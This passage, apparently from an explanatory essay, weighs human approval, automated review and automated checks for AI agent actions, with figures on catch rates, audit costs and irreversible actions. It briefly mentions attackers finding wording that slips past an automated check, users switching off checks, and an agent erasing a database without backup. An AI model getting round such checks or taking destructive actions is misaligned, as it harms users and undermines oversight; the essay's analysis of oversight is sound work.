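Suppose a filter like this cuts the 4,000 daily items to 400 but wrongly approves four of the 40 bad ones. No one sees those four, and the other 36 are among the 400 that people still review. About 9% of the items people review are then bad, up from 1%. Approvers have up to ten times as long for each item, and the higher share of errors should help them stay alert.

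Whether sending approvers fewer requests is safer depends on how much better they get at catching bad items. If they used to catch 80% of bad items, they now have to catch 89% of the ones they see to let through the same number overall. If they were mostly clicking without reading and caught only 20%, they now need to catch only 23%. Reducing requests is therefore particularly useful against rubber-stamping, but less certain to help a team that already checks carefully.

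Human auditors would still need to sample the 3,600 items that the filter approves, because nobody else looks at them. They should also check whether people now assume that anything the filter approves is safe, and have stopped restricting what the agent can do.

### Automated review of every approval

An AI system could instead review every approval afterward and pass suspicious ones to the auditors. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, the automated check stopped 88% of the dangerous commands that the testers had let through. If the AI reviewer did as well on the 8 wrong approvals a day and wrongly flagged 2% of the good ones, it would send the auditors about 84 items a day. The auditors would have about as much work as in the random audit, but they would find about seven wrong approvals a day instead of roughly one a week.

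Automated review of every approval would also make the threat to a careless approver much more credible. A penalty of about $57 would be enough to make checking worthwhile, compared with more than $1,250 in the earlier example with a 5% audit rate.

These figures may overstate how well the automated reviewer works, because the testers' commands were clearly dangerous and a wrongly approved benefits claim can be much harder to spot. If the reviewer is similar to the AI system that proposed the action, it may make the same mistakes. More than 90% of the flagged items would be false alarms, so the auditors might start dismissing them without looking. The employer therefore still needs to have auditors check a small random sample of the approvals the reviewer did not flag, and to plant some errors among those it did.

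If the automated reviewer works within seconds, there is little reason to wait until after the approval to use it. Running it first could prevent the bad action.

### Replacing the approver with an automated check

Anthropic took this further by making an automated check the default in Claude Code. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. At the software company Gusto, the check blocked something in about 10% of sessions, but that figure doesn't measure how often it was right to do so. A vendor's interviews with satisfied customers are also weak evidence of safety, much weaker than the tester study.

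Even these customers kept some decisions for themselves. One Gusto engineer still verifies each step by hand when an agent works on live infrastructure. The Nuro engineer reviews comments on colleagues' code before the agent sends them, and a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set the check not to approve emails or messages to other people. They review actions themselves when a mistake would be serious or would affect someone else, which seems a better use of their attention than answering a prompt before every command.

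For routine agent actions, this evidence favours replacing human approvers with an automated check rather than auditing them. Auditing would have to improve people's checking enormously to match the automated check's catch rate in the tester study, and the research on monitored workers doesn't suggest an effect that large.

The case for replacing human reviewers with automated checks is weaker for decisions about people. An employer that did this in hiring would lose the evidence of independent human review that Colorado accepts, and could bring its tool under California's rules. A rejected applicant may also reasonably object on grounds the check was not designed to consider.

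Human audit is still useful when an automated check replaces the human approver. It has no deterrent effect, since the check doesn't fear a penalty, but its correction effect can be much larger than with people, because a developer who fixes a mistake in the check can prevent it in every later session. Relying on the same check everywhere also creates a risk that an attacker who finds wording that gets past it may be able to use that wording against thousands of users before anyone notices.

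The check is also easier to test than a human approver. Auditors can show a person only a few planted errors a week, but a developer can run the check on 1,000 dangerous actions at once and estimate its catch rate to within about two percentage points. Auditors should repeat the test whenever the check or the agent changes, and sample real actions to find dangers that the test leaves out. They should also sample blocked actions, because users will be tempted to turn off a check that stops too much legitimate work.

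### Actions that nobody can undo

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, which stops or changes a particular output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, which uses information about many outputs to prevent future harm. An audit of past approvals is systemic oversight, so it can help prevent another file deletion but can't restore files already deleted.

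A late audit still helps the person affected by a reversible mistake, such as a wrongly rejected expense claim, but it doesn't help the owner of a database that an agent has erased without a backup. Dhanorkar and colleagues mention such a case, involving an agent from the software company Replit. Audits can protect against irreversible mistakes only by deterring careless approvals, which depends on approvers being able to see the danger and expecting someone to check.

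An employer should therefore concentrate on prevention when the damage would be permanent. The simplest safeguard is to forbid the action, as Nuro's engineers do for the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete entire folders. Another is to make the action reversible, for instance by keeping deleted files for 30 days or holding large payments overnight, so that the auditor can review the deletion or payment while it can still be undone.

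Some necessary actions cannot be reversed, such as sending a confidential document to a client. If 20 of the 4,000 daily items are like this, a second person could also decide on each of them. At ten minutes per item, this would take a little over three hours a day, about a quarter of the time the random audit takes. The second person has to judge each item without seeing the first approval, or the second decision may be no more independent than most of the hospital double-checks.
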